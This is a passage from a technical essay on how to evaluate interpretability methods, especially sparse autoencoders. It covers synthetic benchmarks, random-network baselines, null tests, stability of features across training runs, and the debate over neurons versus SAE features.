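The data imitate some of the structure that researchers expect in a language model. A few features are common and most are rare. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 family trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Two features with the same parent are never active together. The recommended SAE has 4,096 features, so it can't represent every true feature separately.

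Two measures show how well an SAE has recovered the true features. One is a version of the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) that uses the cosine similarity between matched directions instead of the correlation between activation values. The other, the F1 score, measures whether an SAE feature is active at the same times as the true feature it best matches, and falls with both false alarms and misses. The best SAEs reached an F1 score of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes.

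Reconstruction was a poor guide to how well a design recovered the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a design called matching pursuit, which chooses features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1 scores. When they represented the same features in fewer dimensions, it reconstructed even better but recovered the true features less well. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, despite reconstructing poorly.

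*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in simpler data, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the 3,200 features, with recovery defined as a cosine similarity above 0.8. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common features.

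### Which scores track the truth

For the last part of the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and then built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP. A typical probing task was to say whether feature 1,347 was active. Other tasks used combinations of features, since a human concept such as "the letter L" might correspond to two features in a model, one for the capital and one for the lower case. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so this test couldn't cover them.

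Chanin assumed that each SAE would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. Tasks about the rarer ones served as a control, because a score on features that the SAE doesn't represent shouldn't reflect its quality. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the MCC across the 35 SAEs. The columns show how many features the probe could use or the tester removed:

| Score and type of task | 1 or 10 | 4 or 100 | 16 or 500 |
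|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single common features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, single rare features (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did well. It tracked the MCC on tasks about features the SAEs could learn and had little relation to it on the control tasks. But its scores saturated with 16 features allowed, when almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate on the single-feature tasks, although the MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A loop that used this score would have to separate good SAEs from mediocre ones by differences of less than one percentage point. Allowing fewer features or setting harder tasks reduces the saturation.

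TPP was unrelated to the MCC at its standard setting of ten features, and at every setting it tracked the MCC better on the control tasks than on the actual test tasks. SCR looked reasonable with ten features removed, but with 500 removed it tended to rank the SAEs in the wrong order.

SCR also failed a simpler check. Chanin constructed a perfect SAE, or oracle, whose features were the 4,096 most common true features, active at exactly the right times. With ten features removed, SCR ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the oracle represents the unwanted attribute with very few features, so removing ten would also remove some that the probe needs. An SAE that spreads the attribute over ten features would lose less. If so, SCR penalises SAEs for separating concepts cleanly, even though it was designed to reward them for it.

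Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP, and considers sae-probes the most reliable alternative.

### Damaging an SAE on purpose

A benchmark should also detect a broken SAE. Chanin damaged the 16,000-feature SAE in two ways. In one version, the decoder's directions were shuffled, so each feature was active at the right times but had another feature's direction. The other version had random weights throughout, adjusted to keep about the same number of features active. These scores come from a reduced version of the tests, so they differ from the earlier ones:

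| Score | Original | Directions shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five features | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten features removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten features removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the directions did not change the first three scores, because they depend only on when each feature is active. If researchers steered a model with the shuffled SAE, nearly every feature would push the activations in the wrong direction, yet that SAE would score as high as the original on both versions of sparse probing. A loop that relies on probing therefore needs a second score that depends on the decoder, such as RAVEL.

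The last column shows how much of each score requires no learning. On sparse probing, an SAE with random features scores 0.744, above the 0.5 expected from guessing, because a few of its 16,000 features will match almost any label fairly well by chance.

### SAEs with a random half

Korznikov and colleagues used stronger baselines, in which part of the SAE stays random while the rest trains normally:

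- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions are random and fixed, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine what each feature responds to, but the SAE learns its threshold and its direction.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

If a score measures what an SAE has learned, they argued, a fully trained SAE should beat all three easily. They trained each version on 500 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B's activations, with 73,728 features. These are the averages over three training runs for the BatchTopK design, where causal editing is the RAVEL score:

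| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current scores can't prove an SAE has learned meaningful features.

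The detailed results favour training more than this suggests. In the table, the soft-frozen decoder is the best baseline on variance explained and causal editing, and the frozen decoder is the best on both probing scores. No baseline matches the trained SAE on all four. Across two models, three layers and two designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

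The shuffling experiment showed that probing depends only on the SAE's encoder, so a baseline with a frozen decoder can still learn everything that probing measures. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer baseline, and the trained SAE was significantly better than it at one-feature probing in five of six comparisons. Automated interpretability also depends only on the encoder, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features scored above 0.7. However, the frozen encoder's random features were still 13.8 percentage points better than guessing at probing, compared with 22.1 for the trained SAE, so more than 60% of the apparent success needed no learning about what features should respond to.

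The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is almost no chance of a true feature lying within the permitted distance of any of the random starting points, and they infer that the SAE must rely on nearly random directions. But a direction can get much closer to a true feature without reaching it. Suppose a feature starts in direction $r$ and a true feature $f$ is perpendicular to it, as is nearly always the case in 2,304 dimensions. Training can then move the feature to

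$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f,$$

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the true feature. For two random directions in this space, the typical figure is about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a great deal about the true features, and its good scores are weak evidence against the benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues did try a stricter limit of 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31. Causal editing fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

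The causal editing scale is also misleading. The score averages how well an edit changes the chosen fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, so an edit with no effect would get about 0 for the first and 1 for the second, or 0.5 overall. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing, but it scored 0.485 on causal editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527, so on that model the test can hardly distinguish a working SAE from a useless one. In the table above, the frozen decoder's 0.554 is likewise only about a quarter of the way from 0.5 to the trained SAE's 0.720.

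Supporters of SAEs could object that features may be meaningful in groups even if no single one is. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer features one at a time, so features that made sense only in groups would not be enough for this work. They also note that the best baseline came within 3% to 8% of the trained SAE when the probe could use five features. But in the results above, the trained SAE's lead over the best baseline grew from 0.029 with one feature to 0.052 with five, which gives the objection some support.

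Their conclusion is about evaluation, and they say it isn't a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing the results score by score.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Another baseline is an SAE trained normally on a language model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of them. One version was the model before any training, and another had all its weights replaced with random numbers of similar size. They also included a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, so even the input had no consistent structure.

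A language model described 100 features from each SAE. To test the descriptions, the language model was given a text with certain words marked and had to judge from the description whether those were the words on which the feature was active. The scores for trained and randomised models largely overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored somewhat lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

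The features of the random models show how this is possible. One was active on the word "small", another on "tasks" and another on "Stark", in both "Tony Stark" and "Starkville". A random transformer still gives each word its own consistent vector, and random layers can preserve that structure. If the input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

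$$Wx = (WD)\,z,$$

which is a combination of new directions with the same sparse strengths $z$. The SAE can then find a feature for each of many words, and a feature for one word is very easy to describe.

These descriptions are correct, since the activations do contain information about which word is present. Heap and colleagues accept that the SAE may be describing the random network faithfully. But a high score is not evidence that a feature is part of a computation the model has learned, because features from a random transformer, which has learned no computations, can also score highly.

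A simple additional measure did separate the models. For each feature, Heap and colleagues recorded the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token $t$, and calculated the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that is active only on the token "small" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained models, which fits the idea that those layers represent more abstract concepts, but it generally stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different words and still easy to describe, such as one for economic development and business.

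Entropy is useful for checking whether a good interpretability score comes from anything beyond single words, but it shouldn't become the new target by itself. The control had the highest entropy because its features responded to unrelated words.

### Dead salmon and null tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for how many would pass by chance. With a 5% threshold, about 50 of every 1,000 unrelated locations will pass.

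*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake with a language model. A version of BERT with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Several directions in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A standard correction for multiple comparisons should remove these correlations, but not the harder cases, where a result is far above chance but no better than a random network would give.

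For those cases, the paper recommends a null test, which applies the same method to the trained network and to randomised networks of the same design. If $K$ randomised networks give scores $T_1, \dots, T_K$ and the trained network gives $T$, the usual randomisation test calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of } T_k \geq T}{K + 1}.$$

With 19 randomised networks, the trained network has to beat them all to reach $p = 0.05$. Researchers can also keep the word vectors and randomise everything else, which tests whether the information was already in the input. Comparing the trained model with a partly trained one tests whether a feature appeared late in training. Interpretability researchers have an advantage here over neuroscientists, who can't build a brain with the same anatomy but random connections.

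*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such a test "a low bar", because it rules out only the explanation that the network has learned nothing relevant. Incompatible explanations can all pass. In the earlier example, tool A reported the model's two variables and tool B reported their sum and difference. Both results depend on what the model has learned, so both tools would do better on it than on a random network. Linear probes for "black" and "white" also did somewhat better on Othello-GPT than on an untrained network, although the model didn't use those labels.

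### What the synthetic tests assume

These tests can compare a score with the truth only on the synthetic data, which favour SAEs. Every feature in the data is a direction, and only a few are active at a time, as the SAE design assumes. Real models may represent some things differently, for example along curves. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. They therefore treat their benchmark as a minimum requirement. An SAE design that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds may still fail there.

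The same reasoning applies to scores. SCR and TPP failed in conditions that should have suited them, which is a strong reason to stop using them. The success of sparse probing is weaker evidence, because Chanin built the probing tasks from the true features. On a real model, people write the tasks without knowing the features. Suppose the tasks had been built from sums and differences of pairs of true features. Tool B, with an MCC of only 0.71, would then have beaten tool A, with an MCC of 1, at one-feature probing. The rank correlations of 0.5 to 0.9 apply when the tasks match the model's variables or simple combinations of them, and no synthetic test can establish that tasks written by people do.

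The results also depend on details of the synthetic data. Chanin repeated the analysis on three altered versions, in which features were active more often, less often or with more variable strength. The rank correlation between SCR and the MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90. These figures are rough because each version had only five trained SAEs. Sparse probing still tracked the MCC in two of the three versions, but in those two its correlation on the rare-feature control tasks rose to about 0.7, so the control no longer worked as intended.

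Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plan to add data in which features are not simple directions. Researchers could then check whether the same SAE designs score highest under each assumption about features. If they don't, the choice between designs depends on how language models represent concepts, which a higher benchmark score can't establish.

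## Comparing features found by independent methods

If two feature methods both find a model's variables, their features should match even when the methods started from different places. Comparing them doesn't require human labels, so it can reveal mistakes that a task score would miss. What a match shows depends on what the methods still have in common:

| What changes | What usually stays the same | What agreement helps rule out |
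|---|---|---|
| The SAE's random seed | Model, training text, design and size | An accident of one training run |
| The dictionary size | Model, training text and design | An effect of how many features the SAE may have |
| The kind of method | Model | An effect of one method's assumptions |
| The model | Much of the training text and architecture | A peculiarity of one model |

Agreement is stronger evidence further down the table, where the results share fewer assumptions. But disagreement is harder to interpret there, because two models may really compute with different variables.

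### Changing the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. To compare two SAEs, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired features once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

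By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35% of a typical SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that training more SAEs with different random seeds would never reduce this to zero.

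Many of the unmatched features were easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature assigned to it in the other SAE was active on short strings of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE would have seen no sign of the first feature.

### Unstable features in a shared space

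In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature with a similar decoder direction. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because this matching rule ignored the encoder.

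Removing stable features harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number compensated for unstable features being active less often. Unstable features also tended to track spelling. Substrings appeared in 39% of their automated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

Seed stability also distinguished a trained model from a random one, which automated interpretability had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the features could still get high interpretability scores.

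To see why some features are unstable, suppose a dictionary contains three directions in one plane: $a$, $b$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. The activation $a+b$ could come from the first two features, each at strength 1, or from the third alone at strength $\sqrt2$. More directions in the plane create more alternatives like this, and different runs can arrive at different ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs located the plane itself in roughly the same place.

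Something similar may happen in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable features also accounted well for those of other runs. But the unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any vector, so some of this agreement is expected by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that the mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

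Features that match in direction may still affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs also have the same effect on the output when removed. In the image model DINOv2, the share of matched pairs that did so rose between layers 6 and 11.

### A consistency score

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, they argue that researchers should report agreement between runs as a standard score, and that good design choices can make that agreement high. Their score, PW-MCC, is the average cosine similarity between matched directions, as in SynthSAEBench, but it compares two trained SAEs instead of an SAE and the true features.

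TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on average on a language model's activations. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the lower percentages above, because a high average can include many poor matches. If 75% of the features match at 0.97 and the rest at 0.30, the average is also about 0.80. Researchers should therefore report the distribution as well as the average.

Song and colleagues base their optimism partly on a theorem about sparse dictionaries. It requires that no two different combinations of up to $k$ active features produce the same activation. (The three directions in a plane violate this for $k = 2$.) If two dictionaries meet this condition and both perfectly reconstruct a suitable set of examples using $k$ active features per example, they are the same up to the order and scale of their features.

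For a dictionary of $n$ features with $k$ active, the set of examples that guarantees this has $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ members. That is 940,800 for 16 features with three active, and about $10^{363}$ for one of the GPT-2 SAEs, which has 16,384 features with 64 active. Smaller sets may be enough in practice. With 50,000 examples of 16 artificial features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs recovered the true directions with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs of the standard design. Agreement between runs closely tracked how well they recovered the true directions.

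In that experiment, the TopK SAEs had the right number of features and the right number active at once. Nobody knows either number for a language model, so agreement between runs may be a less reliable guide in that case.

### Whether newer designs agree more

If refinement brings SAEs closer to the model's variables, newer designs should agree across seeds more than older ones. Gerasimov and colleagues compared five designs on the same layer of GPT-2, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity:

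| Design | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty (2023) | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK (2024) | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK (2024) | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK (2024) | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (2024) | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| BatchTopK (2024) | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK (2025) | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |

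The L1 SAE, the oldest design, is the most stable. It reconstructs the activations about as well as the sparsest TopK SAE, but 76% of its features are stable, compared with 62% of the TopK SAE's. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap between L1 SAEs than between TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

Later SAE designs have had mixed effects on stability. JumpReLU is more stable than TopK at the same level of reconstruction, HierarchicalTopK recovers most of the lost stability by giving up some reconstruction, and BatchTopK makes no difference. On this evidence, the refinement loop has improved the score it selects for without making SAEs agree more. However, the evidence covers only one layer of one small, old model, and nobody has published the same comparison for a current one.

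Longer training doesn't eliminate unstable features either. Their share among TopK features fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens.

The L1 design's stability doesn't show that it is closer to the truth. On Song and colleagues' artificial data, the order was reversed, and TopK did far better. L1 SAEs also underestimate feature strengths in every run, and comparing directions can't reveal this error.

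Some researchers now try to make SAEs learn similar features across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the ones that reappeared most often to initialize new SAEs. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) instead adds a constraint on the SAE's weights. Such methods can make SAEs more reproducible, but agreement between runs is no longer independent evidence that the features are right once researchers have selected for it.

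### How runs can agree on a mistake

If every run produces the merged "comma" feature, the runs are all wrong in the same way, and the usual matching threshold of 0.7 might not reveal the error. Suppose the model represents "punctuation" along a direction $p$ and something specific to commas along a perpendicular direction $c$. A feature that merges them equally has the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, and its cosine similarity with either direction is 0.71. This is above the threshold, so even a comparison with the true directions could count the merged feature as a success.

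Features from different training runs may also match because the runs started from the same random seed. Earlier work had matched features between neighbouring layers using Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the successful matching probably depended on this.

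Both seed studies also kept the order of the training text fixed. This isolates the effect of the starting weights but leaves out any disagreement that different text would cause.

### Changing the dictionary size

Researchers once hoped that a large enough SAE would find a model's canonical features, a unique and complete list of features that can't be divided further. If so, larger SAEs would keep the features of smaller ones and add whatever was missing. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

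The first technique, called stitching, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. Suppose an activation contains one unit of "blue" and the smaller SAE reconstructs 0.9 of it, for a squared error of 0.01. If the added feature also contributes 0.9 of "blue", the total is 1.8 and the error rises to 0.64. If the added feature instead represents something the smaller SAE missed, the error falls.

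Leask and colleagues found that some features in larger SAEs were missing from smaller ones, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete. Others overlapped with features in the smaller SAEs and could replace them. By adding the new features and swapping the overlapping ones, the researchers could go step by step from an SAE with 768 features to one with 12,288, and reconstruction improved on average at each step.

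Larger SAEs can split a feature into finer ones. An earlier study, for example, found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. But some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in the smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". These SAEs were combining old features as well as dividing them, so they were not simply more detailed versions of the smaller one.

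Leask and colleagues examined such combinations by training a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE split a feature for "Einstein" into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts resembled features from smaller SAEs.

This shows that a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily contain more basic units, but it doesn't show which units the model uses. A model could combine "scientist" and "Germany" into an "Einstein" variable and then use that variable to recall facts about him. In that case the larger SAE's "Einstein" feature would match a variable the model uses, even though its direction can be divided. The meta-SAE is also trained to find sparse descriptions, so it relies on the same sparsity assumption as the SAEs it analyses.

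Paulo and Belrose also found that SAEs trained from different seeds agreed less as dictionary size increased, and they concluded that SAEs seem to diverge with scale. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend presenting SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. This advice is reasonable for someone who wants a useful tool, but following it means giving up the claim that refining tools by task performance has found the model's own concepts.

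### Neurons as a different kind of unit

Neurons offer a more independent comparison because they are part of the model and don't depend on a sparsity penalty. They are also the same in every analysis, but only because finding them requires no training, so this stability isn't evidence in their favour.

Cammarata argues that SAE research started from a misdiagnosis. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. He examined what activates individual neurons, traced their connections to other neurons, and watched them develop during training. He also revisited the examples that had persuaded researchers of superposition.

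A neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. In one circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata found that no later neuron reads that combination.

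He also trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. If lack of space caused superposition, the smallest networks should have packed unrelated things into the same neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is better evidence than rereading old examples, because the two explanations predict different results.

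Cammarata proposes that most of the remaining mixtures form as neurons add related meanings, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". But someone who looks hard enough can connect almost any two things, and another observer could reasonably count detecting "iy" and "do it yourself" as two separate functions. Cammarata's percentages depend on such choices, and he says they shouldn't become a target.

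A companion study by Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tests descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. An AI agent writes each description, and a second model uses it to predict the neuron's behaviour. The predictions distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since even a vague description such as "boats" would exclude most random text. In a harder test, the second model simulated the neuron's activity token by token, and the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

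Among the critics, Chris Potts said the essay doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, and Jacob Hilton said it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Both objections could hold even if most neurons are easy to describe, because describing every neuron might not explain how the model behaves. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata himself says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

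inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, checked a narrower claim. Tigges and colleagues had found that they could switch off the weakest 92% of neuron activations and raise the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models are therefore sparser as a proportion, but a researcher tracing a computation has about 20 times as many neurons to follow. The study hasn't yet tested the 90% estimate.

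Another criticism concerns the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that serves one function in ordinary text may serve another on prompts that nobody has tried.

SAEs and neurons may also suit different parts of a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the main list of activations that runs from layer to layer, but not in the neurons, because the main list needs compression more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons while SAEs trained on the main list still have a real mixture to separate.

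### Whether task scores could have exposed the wrong unit

If Cammarata is right, much of the refinement work since 2023 has compared versions of the wrong kind of unit. One SAE outperforming another doesn't show how either compares with neurons.

Cunningham and colleagues did include neurons, which scored lower than SAE features on automated interpretability. But that score depends on describing the text that activates a unit, so a neuron with a simple role can still score poorly. For example, the automated description of the Llama neuron that promotes "John" doesn't mention that word. Cammarata describes another example, a neuron for the *Titanic* that seemed to have unrelated functions. It was often detecting that the next word was "boat", but his tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

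A task based on the model's own computation could have revealed more. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features and built a method for tracing circuits directly through neurons. The paper appeared in January, nine months before Cammarata's essay, and Arora and Wu had also worked on AxBench. Researchers could have run a similar comparison in earlier rounds if they had kept neurons as a baseline.

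A tie in sparsity between SAEs and neurons doesn't establish that neurons are the model's variables. It does mean that using SAEs instead of neurons needs justification, since SAEs take more compute to train and add errors of their own. Neurons also perform about as well as trained methods at steering.

The loop is vulnerable here because its third step keeps only what scores best. Once neurons had scored worse on one metric, later researchers had little reason to test them again, even after the metrics and models had changed. The judgment against neurons may have been partly right for older networks such as the original InceptionV1. Researchers should therefore keep rejected units as baselines and score them again whenever the benchmark or type of model changes. Otherwise, they may spend most of their effort ranking designs whose differences are too small to measure, as in Chanin's tests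 of similar SAEs.

### Agreement between models

The broadest comparison is between models that different people trained. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They found, for example, that the better a language model predicts text, the more it organises captions the way vision models organise the matching pictures.

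Huh and colleagues found each item's nearest neighbours in two models' representations and calculated the share that the models had in common. The highest score between language and vision models was about 0.16 out of 1, far above the 0.01 expected by chance with ten neighbours per item and 1,000 items. At that score, the models share an average of only 1.6 of the ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether a score so far below 1 reflects noise or a real difference between the models.

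*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that scores on common similarity measures rise with the size of the networks, even without real agreement. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent convergence in overall structure, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

Even perfect agreement on neighbours would not identify a model's variables. Suppose one model computes with $z_1$ and $z_2$ and another with their normalised sum and difference, $u$ and $v$. For any two items,

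$$(\Delta u)^2 + (\Delta v)^2 = (\Delta z_1)^2 + (\Delta z_2)^2,$$

so all distances are equal and every item has the same neighbours in both models. Natural latents likewise give a reason to expect two good predictors to contain the same information, but not to store or use it in the same form.

A more specific comparison matches individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work that matched SAE features across language models with different architectures. Such a match is evidence that a feature is not peculiar to one model, but both sets of features still reflect the assumptions of SAEs. The models also learned from similar text, which people wrote using human concepts. A feature for French found in both models could be part of each model's computation, or just a pattern in the text that an SAE can easily pick out.

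Models can learn different features, so disagreement between them doesn't show that a method has failed. The DNA models with strand symmetry built in didn't seem to learn features that appeared in models without it, probably because they didn't need them. An accurate method should show that difference. A feature found in ten models is a good candidate to look for in an eleventh, but developers have to test the eleventh to know whether it uses that feature.

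## Testing new predictions and interventions

A tool can score well on a benchmark because researchers selected it for its score, and two methods can agree because they share an assumption. Tests that weren't used to select the tool give stronger evidence that it has found the model's own concepts, especially if they differ in kind from the tests that were used.

### Selection and success

Scientific realists argue that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) explains the success of theories without assuming that they are true. Mice that didn't run from cats left few descendants, which explains why mice run from cats without assuming that they understand them. Scientists likewise abandon theories that fail, so the ones still in use are successful whether or not they are true.

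Realists reply that selection on past tests explains success only on those tests. If scientists keep a theory because it fits ten experiments, its success in an eleventh of a different kind still needs an explanation. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel submitted a wave theory of light for a French Academy of Sciences prize. Siméon Denis Poisson, one of the judges, calculated that the theory implied a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow, which seemed absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Fresnel had not designed the theory to predict the spot, so this was good evidence that light behaves like a wave.

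Fresnel also believed that light waves travelled through an ether filling all of space, an idea physicists later gave up. A successful new prediction supports the assumptions used to derive it, but not necessarily the rest of the theory.

The same reasoning applies to a feature method that has won a benchmark. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the winner tracks a variable the model uses, and an 80% chance that it only fits the chosen tasks. The value of another test depends on how differently the two kinds of tool would do on it:

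| Next test | Chance of passing if the tool tracks the variable | Chance if it only fits the tasks | Researcher's belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks of the same kind | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| A task of a new kind | 80% | 10% | 67% |

The probabilities are invented, but they show why a tenth similar benchmark adds so little evidence. A failure on the new kind of task would lower the researcher's belief to about 5%. DeepMind's team ran a test like this. It predicted that probes on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar harmful prompts, but they did not.

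Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw the same distinction between "mundane" success on the data an explanation was made to fit and "novel" success on later data. They compare the two to a model's performance on training and test sets. In the more demanding version, researchers look for the observations most likely to prove the explanation wrong.

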